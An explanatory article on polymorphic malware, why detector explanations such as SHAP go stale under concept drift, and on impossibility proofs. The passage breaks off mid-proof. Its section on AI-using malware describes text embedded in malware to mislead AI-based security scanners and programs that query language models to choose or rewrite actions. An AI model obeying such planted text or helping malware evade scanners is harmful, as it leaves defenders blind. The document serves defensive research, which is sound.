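# Polymorphic malware and why explanations learned on earlier malware families stop holding

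## What self-changing malware is and what a detector's explanation says

Malware is software written to exploit the people whose devices it runs on. It may steal passwords, encrypt files for ransom, or send text messages at the owner's expense. Antivirus companies and app stores try to recognise it before it runs. The people who write it earn money only while it goes undetected, so they keep changing it. Some changes are ordinary software maintenance, and others disguise the malware. The most elaborate malware disguises itself automatically, so no two copies look alike.

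Machine learning now handles much of malware detection. A detector is a program trained on files that people have already sorted into malware and goodware (harmless programs), and it labels new files as one or the other. Analysts find a bare label hard to act on, so researchers add an explanation, usually a short list of the features that pushed the verdict towards "malware". The list describes one file, as scored by one detector trained on one collection of older files, and the files, detectors and collections all change.

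### Families, variants and disguises

Analysts sort malware into families, groups of malicious programs that share code or origin. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which all members of a family come from the same source code. *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012) calls the term "quite fuzzy", since two analysts may put the same file in different families. Antivirus products also use different names for the same family. For example, Andromeda is also called Gamarue or Wauchos.

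Families also vary widely in size. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) collected 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024, and found 6,787 families among the malicious ones. Twelve families supplied 34% of the malware, while 3,124 families had five files or fewer. An average over a month's malware therefore depends largely on a dozen families.

A variant is one version or copy of a family that differs from the others in code or features. Singh and colleagues sort the causes of this variation into natural evolution (the malware's author adds a function or fixes a bug), environmental evolution (a new compiler or library alters the bytes without anyone editing the malicious code) and polymorphic evolution (automatic rewriting changes the code but not what it does). They expect natural and environmental changes to come slowly. Only automatic rewriting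 produces large numbers of copies that look very different.

These disguises were first meant to defeat signatures, which are patterns, usually of bytes, that analysts write to recognise known families. A signature works only as long as new variants still contain the pattern. Antivirus products therefore also use rules of thumb and machine learning, but some files still evade detection for a while. EMBER2024 includes 6,315 malicious files that no product flagged when they first reached VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products.

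Packing means compressing or encrypting a program so that its real code appears only when it runs. Most of a packed file looks like random data to anyone who reads it without running it. Plenty of harmless software is packed too, so packing alone doesn't show that a program is malicious.

Polymorphic malware changes its outer code in each copy but keeps a hidden main body that does the same thing every time. A signature written for the outer code of one copy fails on the next, but the main body is still exposed when the program runs. Metamorphic malware rewrites its whole body, so even running it may not expose any code that stays the same between copies. Industry writing often blurs the two terms. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, treats "polymorphic" and "metamorphic" as synonyms, so a report that uses either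 word may mean the other.

Singh and colleagues were the first to measure how much a malware family changes beneath its disguise. They put more than 3,500 already unpacked samples from three Windows families in date order and compared each with an early member of its family, using pairs of consecutive machine instructions. Similarity stayed roughly flat over more than five years, so the families seemed to have a fast-changing outer layer and a slow-changing inside. The evidence is weaker than the sample count suggests, because 1,548 of the roughly 1,900 samples from one family, Agent, carry one of only three creation timestamps. Singh and colleagues suspect that many of these may be a single program packed repeatedly, in which case they would be similar even if the family had changed.

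### From a file to a score

A detector takes a list of numbers as input, and a person decides beforehand what each number records. These numbers are called features, and static features are those read from a file without running it. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes an Android detector that uses static features. It reads an app's manifest (the file in which the app declares what it needs) and its code, and collects eight kinds of text string, including the permissions the app requests, the system events it listens for, the sensitive functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. The apps in the study contained roughly 545,000 different strings. The detector represents each app as a row of that many zeros and ones, with a 1 for each string the app contains.

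Training assigns every string a weight, positive if it points towards malware and negative if it points towards goodware. The score of an app x is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains,

$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s ,$$

and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Detectors of Windows malware use a more compressed description. In EMBER2024 each file becomes 2,568 numbers, which record such things as how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look, whether any of 76 telling string patterns appear, what the file's headers contain and details of its digital signature, such as how many certificates it carries and whether they are self-signed.

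Static features take little computation, and Arp and colleagues could use them to score an app on a phone in about ten seconds. But static analysis can't examine code that only appears at run time. The researchers acknowledge this limit and partly work around it by using the functions that load or decrypt hidden code as features.

The alternative is to run the program in a controlled setting and record the functions it calls, the files it opens and the servers it contacts. In *DroidCat*, Cai, Meng and colleagues (2019) argue that such features are potentially harder to disguise, but note that attackers can also obscure system calls, which most earlier run-time detectors relied on. Run-time monitoring is also slow, and a program may not misbehave while it is being monitored. Some run-time features are also not behaviours in the everyday sense. In *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark of Android apps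 from 2013 to 2025, the run-time features that mattered most to the detectors were largely strings and file paths, which a malware author can change about as easily as a domain name.

### Attribution, and one small example

Attribution gives each feature a number for how much it pushed the detector towards its verdict on a file. If the detector adds up weighted features, this number can be computed directly as the feature's weight times its value. For example, a toy detector might add a constant of −2, called the bias, to every score and raise an alarm when the score is above 0.

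| Feature | Weight | Original file | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts domain A | +3 | 1 | 0 |
| Contacts domain B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Runs a background service | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score, with bias −2 | | 2 | −1 |

The original scores 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, so the detector flags it. Domain A contributed three quarters of the positive part of the score, so the explanation an analyst reads is "flagged because of domain A". Then the malware's author moves the server to domain B. No training file contacted B, so its weight is zero. The variant scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the detector misses it, even though the program does exactly the same thing to its victim as before.

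For GoldDream, an Android family that spies on text messages, Arp and colleagues list the five largest contributions to the detector's score, averaged over the family: sending texts (1.07), the hostname of the server that collects the stolen data (0.93), permission to delete apps (0.58), listening for incoming texts (0.56) and reading the subscriber's identity (0.53). The list describes GoldDream well, but while four of the entries reflect what the malware needs to do its job, the hostname reflects only where its owner happened to rent a server. Moving to a new server would lower the score by 0.93 and leave the other four contributions in place. The detector would still flag the app if the remaining contributions were large enough. For another family, Gappusin, the detector did extract the server's hostname, but too little else about those apps looked malicious and it passed them as harmless.

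Most modern detectors are collections of decision trees or neural networks, which have no single weight per feature, so their scores are usually explained with SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the features are the players and the detector's score is the winnings. SHAP starts from the detector's average score over a set of background files. It then reveals the file's features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected score. The credit can depend on the order. For example, if a detector adds 4 points only when a file both contacts domain A and runs a background service, and no background file does either, whichever feature is revealed second gets all 4 points. SHAP averages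 over every possible order, so each feature gets 2.

In symbols, with M features in the set F,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

φᵢ is the credit for feature i, S is the set of features already revealed, and v(S) is the expected score when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The credits and the average score add up to the file's actual score.

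For a linear detector whose features vary independently, the SHAP formula simplifies to weight × (value − average value). Suppose one background file in ten contacts domain A and half of them run a background service. The average score is 0.3 + 0.5 − 2 = −1.2. In the original file, domain A gets 3 × (1 − 0.1) = 2.7 and the service gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Adding these to the average gives the file's score, −1.2 + 2.7 + 0.5 = 2. In the variant, which doesn't contact domain A, the domain gets 3 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.3. An absent feature can therefore have a nonzero SHAP value, which surprises people who expect the list to describe what is in the file.

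### Concept drift

A malware detector becomes less reliable as the files it meets differ more from the files it learned from. Concept drift is change over time in the data a detector sees, or in how features relate to the malware label. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of change, where x is a file's features and y is its label. The distribution P(x) can change, as when a function call becomes more common. The base rate P(y) can change, as when malware becomes a larger share of all files. P(y | x) can also change, which means that the same features now indicate a different probability of malware. The paper adds that it is hard to tell how much of a detector's error comes from each, so security researchers call all three concept drift.

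For explanations, it is useful to distinguish a change in the mix of files from a change in what a feature indicates, although the first can cause the second. Suppose 60% of malware and 10% of goodware run a background service. If half of all files are malware, a file with such a service is malware 86% of the time. If only a tenth of all files are malware, that figure falls to 40%. The service goes from strong evidence of malware to rather weak evidence, even though no program has changed and the same share of each class still runs one.

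A feature that once indicated malware can also come to indicate goodware, or the reverse. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) describes a test for this. The test takes the features significantly associated with malware or goodware in the training data and checks, in each batch, whether they still indicate the same class. If they don't, the detector is relying on outdated associations.

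Researchers disagree about whether malware drift is "real", meaning that P(y | x) changes. Singh and colleagues class it as virtual because the files vary but the concept of malware stays the same. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) likewise argues that new families, changing trends among attackers and updated system libraries affect only the distribution of inputs. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) instead argue in *ADAPT* that changes in goodware cause virtual drift, but evolving malware changes the relation between features and label.

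Whether the label for a given x can change depends largely on what x stands for. If x is the complete program, the label stays the same, since a password stealer from 2012 is still a password stealer. But a detector receives only a row of numbers that many different programs share, and the proportion of those programs that are malicious can change. Barbero and colleagues give the clearest case, a new family whose features can't be told apart from those of harmless apps. They also point out that some requests are suspicious only in context. A request for the phone's contacts, for example, is suspicious from a torch app but not from a messaging app. On this reading, drift depends partly on the choice of features, and there is some support for that. When Alam and colleagues measured how far later Android apps had moved from the training data, the movement was larger under Drebin's huge set of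 strings than under a compact set built from system functions.

Drift within a family is also different from the arrival of a new family. *FARM* (2026) tests the two separately. Even among known families that had evolved, its classifier performed well on some (hotbar, parite and yuner) and poorly on others (simda and upatre).

### Four reasons an explanation stops holding

If "flagged because of domain A" was a correct explanation last year but isn't now, at least one of four things has happened.

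An explanation can change because the file changed, which is the move from domain A to domain B. The detector and its settings stay the same, but a different file gives a different list. An explanation built on a family's outer layer goes out of date with the next copy, while one built on the inside may last for years.

**The population changed.** If domain A belongs to an advertising network and thousands of harmless apps begin to use it, the original malware file still scores 2 and domain A still contributes 3. The explanation still describes the detector's arithmetic correctly, but it is no longer a good reason to think the file is malicious. Population change also affects explanations that researchers average over many files. If one of the dozen biggest families stops appearing, the ranking of the month's most important features will change even though the remaining files and all the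 weights are the same.

Retraining is the usual remedy for a detector's decay, but it can also make the detector's earlier explanations out of date. Arp and colleagues, like nearly everyone in the field, recommend frequent retraining, and each retraining sets new weights. Suppose that after training on both versions of the toy malware, the weights are +0.5 for each domain and +2.5 for the background service, with the bias still −2. The original file now scores 0.5 + 2.5 − 2 = 1. The detector still flags the same file, but the explanation has changed to "because of the background service".

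**The explanation method gave a different result.** This can happen even when the file, the population and the detector stay the same. Suppose we compute SHAP for the first toy detector against a different background, made up of known members of the same family, nine in ten of which contact domain A and all of which run the service. The average score is now 2.7 + 1 − 2 = 1.7. Domain A's credit drops from 2.7 to 0.3, and the service gets none. Both sets of credits are correct, but the first explains why this file scores higher than files in general, and the second explains why it scores higher than the average member of its family.

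Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) make this their central complaint in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* Before running SHAP, the analyst has to choose which features or groups of features count as players, what replaces a missing feature, and which files form the background. None of these choices is obvious in malware, since packing alone can alter a file's byte counts, strings and headers together. They prove that, under one common rule for missing features, a feature the detector never uses can receive credit, and the sign of that credit can flip when the background data change. They also added exact copies of 20 features to a Windows malware data set, and the original features lost 49.5% of their credit to the copies while the detector's performance stayed the same. They describe the detector as fixed throughout, but they also say its decision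 trees chose between originals and copies, which implies refitting, so the result probably reflects a little of the third reason as well as the fourth.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the main attribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. Two runs of SHAP on the same prediction can also rank features of similar weight differently. The number of feature groups in the SHAP formula doubles with every added feature, so software that works with any detector estimates the sum from a random sample of groups.

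To tell these four changes apart, a researcher has to hold three of them constant, which means keeping the old file, the old trained detector, the background data and the random seed. A study that retrains its detector every year and then explains that year's files changes the file, the population and the detector at once. If the background data also comes from the new data, the explanation's settings change too.

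### Criticisms of detectors

Explanations are also used to support detector criticisms, which are published findings about what a detector wrongly relies on or where its reported accuracy misleads. Findings about wrong reliance typically identify a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one data set but is unrelated to malicious behaviour. For example, if all the malware in a collection came from one website and all the goodware from another, any string found only in files from the first website would be a shortcut.

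DroidEvolver, an Android detector, is an example of the second sort. It updated itself without human help by training on its own confident verdicts about new apps as if they were correct labels. Alam and colleagues report that when later researchers corrected biases in the experiment, including an unrealistic ratio of malware to benign apps, the detector began to learn from its own mistakes. This led to more mistakes, and its performance collapsed. Those later researchers built an improved version, but its performance still declined quickly when it had only its own labels to learn from.

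That criticism seems likely to hold up, because it describes a mechanism and the repair only delayed the problem. But the size of the collapse depends on which apps were used, which years they came from, and the proportions in which they were mixed. Criticisms about shortcuts go out of date more easily, because they usually rest on attributions, which can go out of date in all four ways. For example, "This detector relies on domain A" was true of the toy detector's first set of weights but false after the retraining.

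## Observations of malware in the wild, from early viruses to AI-written variants

Antivirus signatures served as explanations long before anyone computed an attribution. An alarm from a signature means "this file is the Vienna virus because it contains these bytes", and an analyst can check that by looking for the bytes. A signature uses no training data or background files, so neither retraining nor a different SHAP setting can change it. It can fail in two ways. The virus can change so that the bytes disappear, or harmless programs can turn up that contain the same bytes. Field reports going back to 1990 describe both.

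### The 1260 virus

In March 1990 the magazine Virus Bulletin (1990) printed search patterns for the PC viruses known at the time, most of them 16 bytes long. Vienna alone had six patterns because several altered versions were in circulation. In the same issue, Fridrik Skulason analyzed 1260, a virus derived from Vienna that added 1,260 bytes to each program it infected. The virus encrypted its body and padded its short decryption routine with a varying number of instructions that do nothing, so the routine looked different in every copy.

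Skulason found that the longest byte sequence common to all infected files was three bytes long, which is too short for a signature. There are about 16.8 million possible three-byte sequences, so a given one appears somewhere in a random 50,000-byte file about 0.3% of the time. Scanning a thousand such files would raise about three false alarms, and real programs repeat byte sequences more than random data does.

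Skulason proposed basing alarms on how the virus was put together rather than on a particular string of bytes. Every infected file began with a jump to a point 1,260 bytes before its end, and the first 39 bytes of the virus always contained a known set of instructions, in some order.

Not every antivirus company could make that change. *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, a history supplied by the antivirus company Dr Solomon's, credits 1260 and three related viruses to Mark Washburn. It gives the longest usable search string as two bytes for 1260 and one byte for a later relative, V2P6. Many vendors relied on search strings that someone else had extracted, and two years later many products still couldn't detect these viruses. Vendors that wrote the more complicated tests got more false alarms, because a test loose enough to cover every form of V2P6 also matched some innocent files.

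### Running a file until its body appears

Encrypted viruses have to decrypt themselves before they can do anything. *Hunting for Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001) describes how scanners came to exploit this weakness. The scanner runs the suspect file in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer's processor, where the file can do no harm. Once the virus has decrypted its body in the emulated memory, the scanner looks for a signature there, because the decrypted body is the same in every copy of a polymorphic virus. The old explanation, that a file is malicious because it contains certain bytes, then holds again, provided the scanner looks for those bytes while the file is running.

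Decryption routines stopped being useful for detecting viruses once they varied between copies. Cascade, an early encrypted virus, used the same routine in every copy, so one signature was enough. Win95/Memorial could produce 96 different routines, and later polymorphic viruses could produce an endless number. When MtE, a reusable engine for making polymorphic viruses, appeared, scanners in one set of tests missed as many as 10% of infected files. Ször and Ferrie point out that a small miss rate can grow. If a user keeps replacing the infected files that the scanner finds, the copies it misses keep spreading, until every file on the machine may carry the virus without triggering an alarm.

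In 2001, Ször and Ferrie wrote that most polymorphic viruses were "considered boring". Metamorphic viruses worried them more, because no snapshot a scanner takes while one is running will match the next copy.

Viruses that change their own code differ greatly in how hard they are to detect, and the number of possible variants is a poor guide to the difficulty. Win32/Ghost shuffles its ten subroutines, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, but ordinary search strings still detect it because shuffling doesn't change the code inside each subroutine. Win32/Evol is harder to detect because it also alters the distinctive constants in its code, so a search string based on those constants no longer works after the third generation of copies.

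Zmist, by a Russian virus writer known as Zombie, takes apart the program it infects, inserts its own instructions among the program's, and reassembles everything so that the program still runs. Ször and Ferrie saw no infected program crash in their tests. They note, as one clue to infection, that the encrypted form of Zmist makes one section of the infected program at least 32 KB larger in memory than on disk. But compressed programs, including harmless ones, can show the same mismatch, so even a correct report of it is weak evidence that a file is infected.

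The Simile virus appeared in March 2002. Perriot, Ferrie and Ször (2002) report in *Striking Similarities* that its source code ran to about 14,000 lines and that about 90% of the virus was code for rewriting itself. The virus could shrink as well as grow from one copy to the next, so its length was no help in detecting it. When run, some copies either decrypted themselves or exited at random, so an emulator could run one without detecting anything suspicious. Beaucamps's *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* later called it the most advanced metamorphic virus of the day, using its author's name for it, MetaPHOR.

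Simile spread in the wild. Some major corporations in Spain sent samples to antivirus companies, and Perriot and colleagues took this as a sign of a minor outbreak. They knew of three variants and found that even people had trouble telling whether a given file was variant A, variant C or something new. This makes it hard to check any explanation that names a variant, because the checker must first know which variant the file is.

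Emulators had other limits. Ször and Ferrie mention viruses that spread only on certain days, or only with a live internet connection. A test run on a Sunday would miss a virus that is active from Monday to Friday. Emulators also had to be fast, because users won't wait long for a scanner.

One response to polymorphic malware was to simplify its code as well as run it. *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization* proposes doing this with compiler methods, such as deleting instructions that have no effect, and names Zmist and Simile as targets. On the 1260 virus, this would have removed the padding and left nearly the same few instructions in every copy. Observed cases can't settle whether any method could work against every possible virus, which would require a proof.

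These dissections are reliable for the viruses they cover because the analysts read the code itself. But the analysts chose these viruses for being unusually difficult, so the cases provide little evidence of how common such malware was.

### One day's files

Security companies exchange suspicious files through shared feeds, so the files can be counted. In *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples*, Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti (2018) examined all 1,261,882 files that one large company received through its feeds on 18 November 2015, none of which it had seen before. They concentrated on the 172,612 ordinary Windows programs among them.

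AVClass, a tool that reconciles the names different antivirus products give to the same file, placed 118,605 files in 1,057 families. Two families that were more than ten years old, Allaple with 54,097 files and Virut with 16,328, made up 59% of the files with a family name. About 89% of everything collected that day had first reached VirusTotal on the same day or the day before, so the typical malicious program in the feed was a new file from an old family.

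The two big families, Allaple and Virut, produce new files in different ways. Allaple is a polymorphic worm that makes several different copies of itself on each machine it reaches. The copies leave characteristic traces when they run, and Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues could easily identify them in a sandbox (a controlled setting for running suspicious programs). Virut infects other programs, so each harmless program it infects becomes a new malicious file. Many of that file's static features come from the harmless program, so an explanation that lists which features raised or lowered a detector's score could easily mix them with features of the virus.

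They also ran all 172,612 programs in the sandbox and grouped them by behavior, leaving out Allaple and files that showed no real activity. Of the rest, 58,018 files fell into 1,853 groups, and 6,846 matched nothing else. In 65% of the groups, at least 90% of the files came from one known family. The whole automatic process handled more than 85% of the Windows programs and left 26,192 that deserved a closer look.

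Nearly a third of the programs had no clear family name, though, and some of those weren't malware. Many were corrupted, or were parts of larger programs that couldn't run alone. The verdicts on individual files also changed a little over the following year. At least one antivirus product began flagging 4,684 files that none had flagged before, while 2,281 files lost all their detections. The files were identical on both dates, so the changes came from the antivirus products, whose verdicts researchers commonly use as labels for training detectors.

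Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues chose a Wednesday, usually the busiest day, in the busiest week of that quarter, so the totals are on the high side. More importantly, a feed counts distinct files, not infected computers, so a worm that changes with every copy will dominate the count even if it reaches few victims. In *A Lustrum of Malware Network Communication*, Lever, Kotzias and colleagues (2017) also found a gap between file counts and network activity, using the traffic of 26.8 million samples collected over five years. The largest families by number of files were mostly potentially unwanted programs, such as software that injects advertising, but conventional malware accounted for most of the domain lookups.

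EMBER2024 was less concentrated in a few families than the 2015 feed, with its twelve largest families supplying 34% of the malware. Real change over nine years may explain part of the difference, but part of it is surely because the 2015 feed was a single day's intake and EMBER2024 was built for training detectors. An explanation averaged over the 2015 feed would depend heavily on the Allaple worm and could change a good deal if an analyst filtered it out.

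### One file on many machines

Running a program gets past its outer disguise, but the program can behave differently on each run. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measured this variation using 7.6 million recordings that an antivirus product made on 5.4 million real Windows computers during 2018. Each recording lists a program's actions, such as creating a file or changing a system setting.

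One study made an unusually clean comparison by using runs of byte-identical files. It covered 2,424 malicious programs, 1,621 potentially unwanted ones and 22,443 harmless ones, each seen on at least ten machines. For each program, the study measured the interquartile range of the number of actions per run (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles). The median gap was 59 actions for malware, 19 for unwanted programs and 8 for harmless ones. For file creation alone, it was about 34 for malware and under 2 for harmless programs.

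The worm Ramnit runs an extra attack on machines that have a vulnerable version of Windows 7 and a user without administrator rights. The attack creates a large number of mutexes (named locks that programs use to coordinate). Ramnit skips this step on other machines. Windows 7 was a popular choice for sandboxes, so an analyst could easily have written a rule that identified Ramnit by these mutexes. The rule would have missed the worm on most of the machines it infected.

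When run again on the same machine in a later week, harmless programs mostly reused the same file names and settings, while at least half of the malicious ones reused no file names. One cryptocurrency miner created a particular set of files only until 18 January 2018. Based on a few such cases, Avllazagaj and colleagues suspect that the malware whose behavior changes most over time depends on outside servers, which can be changed or shut down while the malware file stays the same.

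Some behaviour was stable across machines. The malware Glupteba, for example, varied its file names but always gave one of its mutexes the same name. On average, the file names from a single run were enough to recognise 82% of a program's runs on other machines. Adding runs from other machines helped until there were about three, while rules based on folder paths needed about seven. So an explanation based on a single run will often work on other machines, and a few more runs make it considerably more reliable.

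Grouping programs by behaviour was affected more. Avllazagaj and colleagues repeated a well-known clustering experiment with several recordings per program, and a third of the programs had recordings in more than one cluster. Such experiments usually record each program only once, which hides the inconsistency. The behavioural groups that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues found in the 2015 feed may have the same weakness.

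This variation doesn't affect a detector that reads files without running them, because the bytes were the same throughout. A detector that uses run-time features would record different values for the same file on a different machine, and its explanation could change with them. In the toy example, the malware's author had to edit the program to replace domain A with domain B, but here a different machine or date is enough to change the program's behavior.

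The study by Avllazagaj and colleagues provides little evidence about polymorphic malware, because a copy that exists on only one machine can't be compared across ten. It also covers only programs that had already got past the antivirus product's static checks. It has no data on network behaviour, which the researchers expect would vary even more.

### Malware that uses AI models

Simile had to carry its own rewriting code, but a program that can query a large language model over the internet could leave the rewriting to the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes five malicious programs with some connection to AI models and gives the status of each. The February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* adds a sixth, HONESTCUE.

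| Malware | How it uses AI | Status according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Asks a model for commands that gather documents and system details | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for more secrets to steal | Observed in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |
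| PROMPTFLUX | Asks a model to rewrite its source code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Asks a model for scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Experimental, a proof of concept |
| HONESTCUE | Asks a model for code that downloads and runs further malware | Probably a proof of concept |

The 2025 report warns that attackers have begun to deploy malware that changes its behaviour as it runs. That description fits PROMPTSTEAL, which APT28, a Russian state-backed group, used against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL sends fixed requests to a model and runs whatever commands come back, without rewriting itself. Its behaviour can therefore vary while the file stays the same, much as in the 2018 recordings.

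PROMPTFLUX is the only program in the table built to rewrite itself, and it wasn't working when Google found it in June 2025. Its author had disabled the function that would replace the old code with the new. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the program couldn't yet compromise a victim's network or device. One version was designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite the entire program every hour.

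Even a working PROMPTFLUX would have kept some features constant, because its instructions to Gemini required each new version to include the same decoy program, access key for the model and ability to regenerate. Rewriting could disguise all of these, but each version, unlike Simile, would still have had to contact Gemini with a key that Google could cancel. Google did disable the accounts and other assets connected with the malware.

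The HONESTCUE malware receives source code from Gemini, then compiles and runs it in memory, so this second stage is never written to disk. A detector that reads files can therefore score only the launcher, and its explanations are limited to the launcher too. All the samples came from a single VirusTotal account, which suggests one person or a small group testing their work. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that it had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from experimental AI malware.

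By September 2026, the security company Cisco Talos had released CAIRN, an open-source tool for finding malware that uses AI. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) describes how CAIRN searches information about files, without downloading or running them, for traces such as embedded prompts and the addresses of AI providers. These traces are a kind of signature, and like other signatures they can go out of date. For example, Talos found a piece of text meant to stop an AI-based scanner from analysing a file. Within twelve months of its first confirmed use in an attack, the text had appeared in unrelated malware. An analyst who treated the text as a sign of one family would have been right at first but wrong a year later, even though the original files had not changed.

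The first find from CAIRN that Talos published is CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program built to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It asks four commercial AI models to vote on its next step from a fixed menu of actions, such as stealing data or making itself permanent on the machine. The models don't write new code, but the program needs no attacker-run server to send it orders. The hostname of such a server made the second-largest contribution to Drebin's score for GoldDream. The addresses CLOSEDQUORUM contacts for its orders belong to AI companies that plenty of harmless software also contacts, so they would be much weaker evidence of malware.

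AI-written malware has reached real victims in a simpler form. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) summarises a case investigated by the security company Huntress. On 3 June 2026 an intruder logged in to a network with stolen credentials and ran a script that listed the network's users, computers and groups. Huntress concluded that an AI model had helped to write the script because it still contained a placeholder server name, included an excessive number of fallback methods and printed its results in too many colours. This conclusion is believable, but it is inferred from the script's style.

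The script didn't rewrite itself, and it didn't need to. If an attacker can get a new script for each intrusion, a signature for the last one won't detect it, and there may be no family to assign it to. The rest of the intrusion used ordinary methods, including stolen credentials and legitimate cloud tools for copying out the data, so SC Media's summary advises watching for malicious actions and relying less on known code. One case can't show how common such scripts are, and Google's table lists kinds of malware without counting victims.

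### From variants to explanations

Observations in the wild show that malware changes constantly, and they include a count for one day in 2015, but they don't measure how quickly explanations stop holding. None of these studies kept a trained detector fixed and recorded its attributions as the files changed. Allaple's 54,097 files might all get the same explanation if the detector relied on something the worm never alters, or they might get thousands of different ones, and the file count alone can't show which.

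Field data also has a selection bias that collecting more of it won't remove. Malware enters a feed only after someone finds it suspicious enough to submit, so feeds lack the variants that nobody suspects, which are the ones for which the old explanations have failed most completely.

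## What can be proved about detection and about explanations

Security feeds contain only files that somebody found suspicious, while a proof holds for every program that meets its assumptions, including programs nobody has written yet. But the assumptions may not match real scanners or real malware, so each proof below comes with its assumptions and what it does not rule out.

### No scanner is right about every program

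*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as any program that can infect other programs by inserting copies of itself, exact or altered, into them. It proves that no procedure can examine any program and always say correctly whether it is a virus. Suppose such a procedure, D, exists. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D answers "not a virus". If D calls this program a virus, it infects nothing and so isn't one. If D clears it, it infects other programs and so is one. D is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

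Cohen's argument applies only to a scanner that always gives an answer and never makes a mistake. It doesn't rule out a scanner that flags every program, which would never miss a virus but would be useless because it would also flag every harmless program. The practical question is therefore how many viruses a scanner misses, and how many harmless programs it flags, among the programs people actually have.

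Cohen applied the same argument to pairs of variants. Suppose a procedure D could always tell whether two programs do the same thing. Two variants of one virus could each run D on the pair. If D returns "equivalent", one prints 1 and the other prints 0. If D returns "different", neither prints anything, and they behave identically. D is wrong either way, so no general procedure can decide whether two variants are equivalent. An analyst who wants to apply an explanation of last month's variant to this month's has to compare the two and accept some risk of error.

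According to Cohen, watching a program run doesn't avoid the problem either. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus under his definition, but it acts as one only when it receives particular input. To recognise the infection, a monitor would have to judge that input by its appearance, which he had already shown to be impossible in general. In a review of malware analysis, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list other undecidable problems, including detecting that a program unpacks itself and detecting behaviour that waits for a trigger. Analysts face these two problems in practice with packed files and machine-dependent worms.

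Much detection is still possible, because any particular virus can have a detector that works on it. Cohen's sample virus put the line 1234567 at the start of each file it infected, so a scanner could look for that line. But some virus can get past any particular scanner, for example by using a different first line. In an earlier version, *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) suggested looking for events that are rare in normal use and tolerating some false alarms and some misses, which is roughly what trained detectors do now. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly concludes that researchers have to redefine the problem and aim for what works well in practice.

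### One virus that defeats every algorithm

Cohen showed that every scanner gets some virus wrong, but it could be a different virus for each scanner. His result therefore leaves open whether every known virus has its own perfect detector. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) shows that at least one does not.

Chess and White treat a virus as a set of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others. They construct a virus, W, in which each copy contains a subroutine that decides whether the copy spreads or exits. Each new copy gets a random program as its subroutine, so for any detection algorithm C, some possible copy has C as its subroutine and runs it on itself. That copy exits if C flags it and spreads if C doesn't, so C is wrong about it. Even an analyst who has a sample of W and understands it completely cannot write an error-free detector for it. *Two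 impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a post on Juan Tapiador's blog 3OHA, describes the result as complementary to Cohen's.

The proof also holds under a looser definition of detection, which allows an algorithm to mistake another virus for W. Any such algorithm still either flags a program that just exits or misses a program that spreads. The construction needs an unlimited supply of random bits, but Chess and White also give a version that numbers its copies instead.

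Chess and White thought the practical impact would be small. No customer would complain if a scanner flagged the copy that exits, since it is closely related to copies that spread. Real scanners already give false alarms on an enormous number of harmless programs that will never exist on anyone's computer. But the result does rule out a promise that every known virus can have a detector with no false positives. They asked other theorists for a formal definition of the detection users want, one that counts errors only on programs that really turn up.

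### When perfect detection is possible but too slow

W can take unlimited forms. A virus with a maximum length has finitely many forms, so in principle a scanner could keep a list of them all. Spinellis (2003) showed that a perfect detector for such a virus can still be impractical.

Spinellis's proof uses the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A formula with N variables has 2^N combinations, and no known method solves every such problem without the number of steps growing explosively as N increases. He describes a virus that carries a formula, a counter and a flag. Each new copy tests one combination, adds 1 to the counter, and sets the flag to "true" if any combination so far has worked.

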